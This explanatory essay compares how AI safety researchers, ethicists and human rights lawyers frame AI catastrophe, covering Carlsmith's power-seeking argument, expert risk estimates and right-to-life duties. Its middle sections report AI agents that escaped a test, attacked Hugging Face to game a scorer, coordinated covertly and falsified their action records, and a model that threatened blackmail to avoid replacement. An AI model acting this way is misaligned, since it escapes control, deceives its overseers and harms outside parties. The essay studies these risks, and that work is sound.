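# How ethicists, human rights advocates and AI safety researchers describe AI catastrophe

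## What is meant by existential risk, loss of control and human rights

AI catastrophe is a loose term for the worst outcomes artificial intelligence might cause, from mass deaths or lasting tyranny to human extinction. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines and leave human intelligence far behind. For decades, a few mathematicians, philosophers and novelists explored the idea. Since 2023, governments, UN bodies, churches and civil rights groups have also taken it up, bringing their own ideas of what counts as a catastrophe.

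In September and early October 2026, three prominent people each named a different danger as the gravest they saw in AI. In *HRC63*, a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk (2026) warned that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". Two days later, the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) wrote of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. On 1 October, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the AI industry, called claims of existential risk overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules meant to constrain it.

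Each answer depends on a framing, a way of presenting a danger that settles what is lost, who causes it, what counts as evidence and what remedy fits. The idea draws heavily on the study of news. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, argued in 1993 that people who frame an issue define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a treatment, often all at once. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for different wordings of the same facts. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that the safe programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die under it. In the disagreement about AI, people differ over the facts and over which losses matter most, as well as over wording.

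### Existential risk and catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning in a 2002 paper and refined it in 2013. Under the later definition, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe.

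Extinction is only one way to meet either definition. Bostrom listed three others. Humanity might survive but stagnate permanently before reaching what Bostrom calls technological maturity, roughly the most control over nature that is feasible. It might reach maturity in a form with a terrible and incurable flaw. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them. Ord lists extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody can recover, and a dystopia from which nobody can escape. Ord adds that a small group might impose such a dystopia, but people might also slide into it though none of them wants it, or choose it by mistake and lock themselves in. Any of these outcomes short of extinction would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people were still alive.

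Writers on AI often leave out this wider half. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and several of the most cited scientists in the field signed it. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote that sentence and go further, holding that if researchers build superintelligence (AI far beyond humans in all capacities) with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. A reader who has seen the term only in texts like these could easily think "existential" and "extinction" mean the same thing.

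The definitions concern how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI whose goals conflict with ours, and about one in ten thousand from a volcanic super-eruption. Both are existential risks, so someone can fully accept the concept and still think the danger from AI is tiny.

The word "potential" raises a harder problem. Suppose humanity settled into a peaceful farming life for a million years without developing much further technology. Under Bostrom's scheme, this would be permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a success. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers on global risk, objected in 2021 that such definitions assume a contested, technology-loving vision of the good future. Bostrom and Ord reply that nobody yet knows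 what the best future looks like, which is a reason to keep options open. This reply has some force in the cases of extinction and inescapable tyranny, which close off nearly every option. It seems weaker in the case of the farmers, who may have considered the alternatives and declined them.

Catastrophe is the broader term and means harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover from it. The Black Death was a catastrophe that killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but Europe's population and institutions recovered. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković suggested in 2008 that ten million deaths would be enough for a *global* catastrophe. A disaster could far exceed that threshold without being existential, and much of the argument about AI concerns disasters in this range.

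In ordinary speech, "existential" has at least two other uses. One concerns the survival of an institution. A newspaper owner who calls AI summaries an existential threat means that the paper may close, which could be good or bad for everyone else. The other use comes from existentialism, the philosophical tradition that asks how a human life can have meaning. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits argued along those lines in 2023 that AI is an existential threat of an unfamiliar kind, since people who hand over their judgements to machines may lose abilities that they regard as part of being human, even if nobody dies. If people everywhere lost those abilities for good, Ord's definition might well cover the result.

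Even a single speaker can use "existential risk" in different senses. In a speech that Katanich (2026) reported for Euronews, Türk spoke of an "existential risk to humanity", which fits Bostrom's sense. A week later he wrote in an open letter of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The second phrase has to be read more loosely, because work or privacy can suffer badly without humanity losing its future. Democracy Now!'s headline for the interview with Gebru is looser still, because it applies the phrase to company chiefs who avoid oversight rather than to the machines.

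### Loss of control and alignment

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct or stop, however much or little damage follows. By September 2026, Global Issues noted, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that some of their models had broken out of testing environments. Such an escape does not meet the definition if engineers can shut the model down and undo what it did, because the loss of control is only temporary. A self-copying program that nobody could ever delete would meet the definition even if it were only a nuisance. Loss of control is an existential risk only when the systems are powerful enough to kill everyone or to decide humanity's future for it.

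The term "loss of control" also leaves out a large class of dangers in which people misuse an AI that obeys them, such as a government using one to hunt its opponents.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its developers, its users or society intend. Patel (2026), introducing the interview *Paul Christiano*, describes the task as making a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". The word "we" is ambiguous, because developers, users and the public can want opposite things. The government in the example above has a system perfectly aligned with its own wishes. In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, separated the technical problem of reliably getting any values into a machine from the moral problem of choosing whose values. Solving the technical problem could make failure at the moral one more dangerous.

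### What a human right requires

A human right is a claim that every person has simply by being a person. The UN's member states agreed on a list in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and two treaties of 1966 turned most of it into binding law. One covers civil and political rights such as life, privacy and free expression, and the other covers economic, social and cultural rights such as work, health and education.

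Lawyers call the person with the claim the rights-holder, and whoever must honour it the duty-bearer. Under the treaties, the duty-bearer is the state, which has both negative and positive obligations. A negative obligation forbids the state from doing something, such as reading people's messages without legal grounds. A positive obligation requires the state to act to protect a right, which can include protecting one private person from another.

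In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights held a state responsible for failing to protect someone from a private individual. A man had sexually abused a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability in a privately run home. She could not bring a criminal complaint herself, and a gap in Dutch law prevented her father from doing it for her. The court held that the Netherlands had violated her right to respect for private life because its criminal law had failed to protect her.

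Private companies build nearly all of the most advanced AI, so a human rights case about AI depends heavily on states' positive obligations. The companies' own human rights duties are legally weaker. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies have a "responsibility to respect" rights, which means they should identify, prevent and help repair the harm their business may do. This responsibility is a standard of conduct that no treaty enforces. A person harmed by an AI product may have a claim against the company under national law, and a human rights claim against a state that failed to regulate it.

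A person whose rights a state has violated can demand an effective remedy, which means a hearing before an authority with the power to decide, followed by compensation, a change in the law, or whatever else would repair the wrong. A state may restrict privacy or expression if a law permits it and the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim, but it may never torture anyone. Positive obligations require a state to take reasonable measures against harm, but do not make it liable for every harm that occurs. Much of the international human rights system relies on persuasion. Türk's office can investigate, publish and urge, but it cannot give orders to a state or a company.

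### AI safety and AI ethics

Most expert argument about AI's dangers comes from two research fields. One of them, AI safety, is concerned mainly with dangerous behaviour and misuse of highly capable AI. It grew out of a small group of people worried about superintelligence, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the institute now called MIRI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a wide audience. Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, treated part of it as an ordinary engineering problem. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to work faster, or cover up a mess to score well without cleaning it. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, funded much of the early work. Many of the field's researchers now work at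 the companies that build the systems.

AI ethics is mainly concerned with justice, accountability and the effects of AI on people and groups. Its researchers came from computer science, law, sociology and the history of technology, and much of their early evidence came from software already in use. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict who would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. In 2018 researchers working on such problems launched an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Many of them, including Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, have since turned from faults in particular programs to who owns and directs the technology. The Right Livelihood foundation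 gave Gebru its award for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026).

The two labels describe research traditions tolerably well but are misleading as names for camps. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that AI poses "many real risks" and already does harm, but dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He also defends Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone by 2030, against personal attacks, and welcomes what Coxon revealed about the beliefs of people inside the companies. Inioluwa Deborah Raji's work is usually classed as ethics, but *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which she wrote with colleagues, argues that many AI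 products do not work, which an engineer would call a safety problem. Neither label obviously fits a pope or a UN official such as Türk, whose letter asked for protection both from present harms and from autonomous models that evade human safeguards.

People within one field can also disagree widely. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if superintelligence is built with present methods, while Christiano writes of a "meaningful risk" and has joined the board of a company trying to build it. According to Patel, Christiano also invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique began as alignment research and helped turn language models into products that a billion people use.

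### Five questions for comparing the framings

Since the labels sort people so poorly, comparing their arguments is more useful. Five questions bring out most of the differences. They follow Entman's account of what people do when they frame an issue, with evidence and the standing of victims added because so much of the AI dispute is about them.

1. What is lost? It could be lives, freedoms, equal standing, a way of life or the whole human future. These do not convert easily into one another. Nobody has an agreed rate of exchange between a million deaths and a hundred million people losing the vote.

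2. Who or what causes the loss? The cause might be a machine with aims of its own, a careless engineer, a company, a government, or competition that pushes all of them along. Blame makes sense for some of these and not for others.

3. Who has a complaint? Philosophers use "complaint" for an objection that a particular person can raise on their own behalf. A patient whom a faulty medical system injures clearly has one. It is much less clear that people who will never exist, because humanity died out before their time, have any.

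4. What counts as evidence? Some writers rely on court records and the testimony of people who have been hurt. Others rely on laboratory tests of current models, or on reasoning about machines that do not exist yet. Each kind of evidence can look worthless to someone who trained on another.

5. What remedy follows? The candidates include compensation, licensing, a ban, the break-up of large companies and more technical research. Timing matters here as much as content, since a court usually acts after an injury and some of the losses in question would leave no court to act.

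## The safety argument from loss of control

Many people have argued that humanity could permanently lose control of AI, but few have set out every step. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research. He broke the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each, so readers who disagree with him can identify which premise they dispute.

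A comparison with other animals underlies the premises. Humans are cleverer than chimpanzees but not stronger, and they largely control the fate of chimpanzees, so perhaps humans should hesitate to build something cleverer than themselves. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people choose how to build and train AI.

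### The six premises

All six premises concern the years up to 2070, a date Carlsmith chose because many of his readers should live to see it. The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, using a model of how the world works. That model is good enough to predict what would happen if, for example, they gained more computing power or people tried to switch them off. AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, plans its moves but models only the board, so it lacks the third property. Carlsmith calls systems with all three properties APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

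The next premise is that there are strong incentives to build these systems. Much of the work that people want to automate involves planning, so they will probably want machines that plan. As Carlsmith uses the word, people can have an "incentive" to build something worse than what they want. If the only tables a factory can make efficiently are flammable, it has an incentive to make flammable tables, even though its customers would prefer fireproof ones. The premise could fail if collections of narrow tools that don't plan turn out to do the same work.

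The alignment premise is that it is much harder to build an APS system that would never seek power against its developers' intentions, in any situation it actually encounters, than to build one that would do so but still looks worth releasing. Developers train a modern system until it scores well on some measure of behaviour, rather than writing its objectives by hand, so it may learn an objective that merely correlated with high scores. It might also behave well only because it is being tested. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of only 40%, because fifty years is a long time to make progress and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a great deal.

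Carlsmith then supposes that some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and that together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The fifth premise is that this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. People have a chance to stop it before then. After a serious accident, governments may pass laws and companies may recall products, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to build fewer reactors. Carlsmith thinks such responses could well be enough, but they could fail if AI improves faster than institutions can react, if careful companies lose business to careless ones, or if a system behaves well for years and misbehaves only once resistance is hopeless.

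The last premise is that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects the machines to build a good future could deny this. Carlsmith replies that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that people should choose it freely and knowingly. None of the six premises mentions extinction. Humanity might survive under the machines, in something like the inescapable dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

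### Multiplying the guesses

Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, so their product is the chance that all six are.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 20.8% |
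| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the separate premises.

Critics say this method makes the estimate too low. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise ends up with 53%. If that person splits each premise in two and gives each half 90%, the total falls to 28%, although nothing about the world has changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the "multiple stage fallacy". People estimating each probability should also assume that the earlier premises are true, which is hard to do. For the fifth, they should imagine that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, but it is easy to answer with the present world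 in mind. Finally, the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. A laboratory might release a dangerous system by accident, or people might gradually lose control without any system seeking power.

Carlsmith raises most of these problems himself. He answers that a direct guess at the conclusion still depends on the same steps but hides them. As a check, he redid the calculation with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to his own numbers by then. The instability of his estimates seems more worrying. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also notes that the people he talks to most about the subject mostly worry about it already.

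The total is therefore not very reliable, but the separate figures help to show where people disagree. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and companies were already selling AI agents that plan and act. Anyone who therefore accepts the first two premises as true can leave them out and multiply Carlsmith's other four figures, which gives almost 10%. Bensinger and colleagues argue along similar lines but reach a much bleaker conclusion, because they think it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue goals and that the goals would be wrong. Much of their disagreement with Carlsmith seems to be about the alignment premise.

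### Why malice and consciousness are beside the point

Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a system that plans well enough will tend to acquire them. If people get in the way, harming them may be useful to the system, so the argument does not require it to hate anyone. Greater intelligence would not obviously correct the system's objective. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which will not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it becomes more intelligent.

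For a similar reason, the argument does not depend on whether an AI is conscious. The danger comes from skilled resistance, with or without feelings behind it. Radioactive contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not act to stop people from cleaning it up. To count as a planner, a system only has to behave much as if it used a model of the world to choose actions for their results. Some self-driving cars meet this standard, but thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith does think consciousness matters to how people ought to treat AI.

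In this argument, the system's objectives and the training that produced them cause the catastrophe. No employee, customer or government has to intend the harm, which helps explain why safety researchers so often propose technical remedies first. But the premises about incentives and release are largely about people. A company may release a system it has doubts about because a rival will otherwise release one first, and because most of the damage would fall on others. Someone could therefore accept all six premises and still blame the companies.

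### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In 2021 Carlsmith had to argue mostly from theory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated his premises as narrower claims and spelled out one precondition, that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. An incident in July 2026 bears on several of these claims. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, some of the AI agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on 26 August.

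One of the two was METR, which evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They tried to fool the automatic scorer instead, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their assignment. Some put their own scores at risk to gather information for the rest. Others looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they assessed.

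These findings have limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR says the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. A later breach of OpenAI's own systems was outside the investigators' remit. The records were so long that they used AI models for much of the reading, and the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that they could not rule out that the main model had lied to them.

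Even so, the incident fits Carlsmith's account of how power-seeking arises. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and access, concealment and cooperation were useful for that. METR's findings give no sign that they were hostile to anyone. But the incident falls well short of his fourth premise. It happened during a test of the models, it caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage, and the agents were seeking information about a scorer, not lasting power over people. OpenAI lost control of them only temporarily, for a period of days.

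Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further in her own essay, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). She meant how far the incident had gone towards a takeover, not how likely a takeover was, and METR's main findings include no such judgement. Agents that cheat on a test would lead to permanent rule by machines only if far more capable systems behaved in the same way, companies ran them anyway and people were unable to undo the result. Extinction would also require the machines to kill everyone or let the conditions for human life fail. July's events are not direct evidence for any of this, but they make the alignment premise harder to dismiss, because a leading company tried to isolate the agents and failed.

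### The warnings of autumn 2026

Within weeks, several prominent researchers publicly gave probabilities at or above Carlsmith's revised figure. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on 9 September or shortly before that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Fortune (2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the remark without a time span.

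In September, Christiano wrote that "most people could die", but gave no number. In November he opened the first of three public lectures in Toronto by predicting "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as humans now do, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

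Christiano's figures came out over the following days. Constantin (2026) reported his one-year estimate in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, attaches the 50% to pressing ahead as fast as possible, which is much the same condition. Patel's estimate is for a different event. He gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

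| Who | What would happen | Probability | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Hinton | Human extinction | 10% "not unreasonable" | None given | None stated |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% | One year | None stated |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Near 50% | Three years | Companies fail to take proactive steps |
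| Christiano | AI becomes able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 | One year | No slowing down |

These figures are estimates of different outcomes, though headlines conflated them. A takeover could leave most people alive, and an AI able to overthrow a government might never do it. Hubinger's 10% is for human extinction over ten years, while Christiano's 10% is for a takeover, in a single year, that some or all of humanity might survive.

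The same person also gives different estimates at different times. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. In an interview summarised in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and said that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". Such estimates are still worth something when they come from somebody who has spent years on the problem, especially when they concern the plans of that person's own employer, but they are not measurements like an insurer's accident rate.

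Christiano's warnings also do not quite come from inside the company. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which gave him a seat on its safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business.

### Hidden assumptions

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers to find out what writers on existential risk take for granted. Many of the papers treat AI as a rival to be measured against humans. A considerable share bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often assuming that AI will acquire them in time. Calculated dates and probabilities appear throughout, and give guesses what the reviewers call an "aura of perceived objectivity". Almost no paper discusses the chips, money, ownership and politics on which AI depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than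 to anything policymakers should put first. Wishful worries are problems that are more agreeable to think about than present ones.

Carlsmith's report avoids some of these faults because its premises require neither consciousness nor a sudden leap in ability. His idea of planning comes from humans who book trips and cut down trees, and he names confusion about such concepts as one of the most likely ways for the argument to mislead. The criticism about treating machines as people therefore partly applies to his argument. But describing the agents in July as planners with an objective explained a good deal of what they did, whatever was going on inside them.

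The complaint about numbers applies more to the headlines than to Carlsmith, who gives his 5% estimate with warnings that are rarely repeated when it is quoted. He covers material conditions better than most of the 81 papers, discussing competition between companies, chip factories that cost billions, and how far an AI system would still need human workers. His premise about incentives is still open to challenge, because laws, investors and voters can change incentives, and attaching a probability to them can make them seem beyond human control.

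In one of the few dissenting papers in the sample, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that physical limits and falling research productivity would prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence. His argument is a bigger problem for Christiano than for Carlsmith, because Christiano's short timetable depends on what Patel calls an "intelligence explosion", while Carlsmith's premises could all come true at a slower pace.

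Bareis and colleagues based their review on a search of only two academic databases in September 2024, though they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their sample therefore leaves out Carlsmith's report, MIRI's essays and all the evidence from 2026. They make a good case that many academics have argued badly for existential risk, but the risk could still be real.

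### Power without a rogue machine

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, accepts that superintelligence could end humanity but thinks most people are wrong about where the danger lies. In his talk *ASI existential risk* (2025), he imagined a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for help in making a deadly virus. If the machine complies, nobody has lost control of it. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult in Japan with more than 10,000 recruits, made nerve gas in the 1990s, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse.

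Nielsen's deeper worry is that a cheap, easily made technology capable of destroying civilisation may be possible, an idea Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of one yet, but an AI that greatly speeds up science might discover one, and people, not only a rogue AI, might then use it. Doubting that machines will go rogue is therefore not enough reason to dismiss existential risk.

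Nielsen also thinks that alignment research can make matters worse. Christiano's training technique contributed much to the success of ChatGPT, which helped start a race that has drawn in enormous sums of money. One company may align its own models, but an army or a criminal group can train others for different purposes. Nielsen compares the field to a swimmer with weak arms who trains only their arms. Stronger arms help for a while, and then get in the way. He believes, though he hopes he is wrong, that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similar more likely.

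Safety researchers can answer that each danger adds to the total risk. Carlsmith explicitly excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his 5% estimate does not cover the whole risk. They can also argue that a society using AI to defend itself against engineered diseases would need AI it could trust. Nielsen grants that control may help but denies that it is the crucial thing, because several groups with obedient superintelligences and opposed aims could still destroy one another.

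Another reason Carlsmith singles out power-seeking is that a system that merely malfunctions does not resist correction, so people should be able to contain it before the harm becomes existential. That is persuasive about malfunctions but not about the cultist, who would himself resist efforts to contain the harm. Nielsen has the stronger argument on this point. His own case is weakest where it assumes that attack will outpace defence. He concedes that institutions have coped with thousands of earlier innovations, and his reply that superintelligence may arrive too suddenly for them is itself a forecast.

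The two positions have since moved closer. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, in Patel's account, China could steal a superintelligence, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. This worry is about who holds the technology as well as what it will do. Nielsen would still ask whether any safety work makes the AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere, and a pause to improve the companies' security does not by itself do the latter.

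## The human rights argument from the right to life

Carlsmith's six premises describe how people might lose control of AI, but none of them concerns whether anyone has a duty to prevent it. Human rights lawyers start from the people in danger and ask what their governments owe them. If that includes protection from AI, a state that lets companies take the risk is acting illegally as well as unwisely.

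### Türk's speech and letter

Türk's (2026) half-hour speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, *HRC 63*, was mostly about wars, repression and poverty. In a short passage on AI, he said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" about existential risk. He considered an AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers so that they won't turn it off. He complained that "a handful of men", whom he did not name, had almost unlimited power over AI. He said the freedom they talk about is little more than the freedom to exploit people's data.

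He called for "cast iron guarantees" of AI's safety and security. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification, closer cooperation on security within the industry, and attention to AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

The examples of escape and blackmail match the companies' disclosures. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, in a fictional office scenario, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Türk did not explain how AI might endanger humanity, but a spokeswoman for his office pointed to July's Hugging Face incident, as Farge reported in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. She also mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic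 institutions, which could be catastrophic without being existential.

The complaints about power, data and jobs come from human rights work, and Türk had made them before. According to SpaceDaily, he said in November 2025 that AI could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster", but the threats he listed were to privacy, political participation, free expression and work. In February 2026 he warned a summit in India about inequality and bias, as Sharma reported in *UN rights chief* (2026). His office's June report on digital technologies focused on human rights due diligence, the continuing work of finding and preventing harm to people's rights, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Existential risk seems to have been a late addition to these concerns.

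In the speech, Türk promised to write to AI companies. On 14 September he sent an open letter to both governments and developers, warning that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Global Issues reported that he asked the countries hosting the leading companies to verify what the companies' systems can do, and to make the companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence. He added that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept, an objection that concerns both consent and danger.

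The press does not seem to have reported any company's reply to the letter. Two days before Türk sent it, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier", and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI supported him. Türk welcomed the proposal but said governments must still regulate. On 23 September several developers, including Sam Altman, urged the UN Security Council to establish international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

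Other human rights organisations have taken up dangers that once concerned mainly AI safety researchers. The Institute for Human Rights and Business lists loss of control alongside accidents and malicious use in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and wants independent checks and compulsory disclosure of incidents. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further by calling for a global moratorium on the most advanced AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

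### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

Türk's speech contained no legal argument that states must act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, had already supplied one. All three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Druzin signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Their argument has four premises:

1. States must act to protect people's lives, as well as refrain from taking them.
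2. This duty covers foreseeable threats from private companies.
3. When a threat is grave and irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting.
4. Advanced AI may be such a threat.

Proponents of the right-to-life argument conclude that international law already obliges states to regulate existential risk from AI, even without a new treaty.

Druzin and colleagues don't specify what form regulation should take, but they find an outline in earlier rulings. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of other dangerous activities. A state must also investigate deaths and give victims a remedy. Druzin and colleagues argue that a developer who knows a system is unpredictable and goes ahead anyway should bear more responsibility, whereas some scholars have suggested that developers deserve less blame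 for harm they could not have predicted. They admit that the question of responsibility may be moot if a superintelligence has already ended humanity.

### Threats from private companies

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, gives every human being an "inherent right to life". It requires the law to protect that right and forbids arbitrary killing. The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, explained the duty to protect life in General Comment 36, published in 2019. The comment says that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private people and companies, and that they can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. General comments do not bind states as treaties do, but the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives "great weight" to the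 Committee's interpretations.

One of the cases that Druzin and colleagues cite, *Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay* (2019), shows how the duty applies. Farms had sprayed pesticides close to people's homes. One man died and several of his neighbours fell ill. Paraguay had rules about spraying but had not enforced them. The Committee found that Paraguay had violated the right to life, even though private farms had done the spraying.

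AI companies could stand in the same relation to their governments as those farms did to Paraguay. The state's duty to protect life would apply even if a machine, rather than a person, did the killing. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court held Russia responsible for failing to protect a town from mudslides, which no person caused. The premise about private companies therefore seems sound, although General Comment 36 does not require states to take measures that would burden them disproportionately.

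### How foreseeable the threat must be

In right-to-life cases, a foreseeable threat usually means something more definite than a possible superintelligence. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. It decided that they neither knew nor should have known, and the family lost their right-to-life claim. Existential risk from AI would almost certainly fail that test, because nobody can identify the victims or say when they would be harmed.

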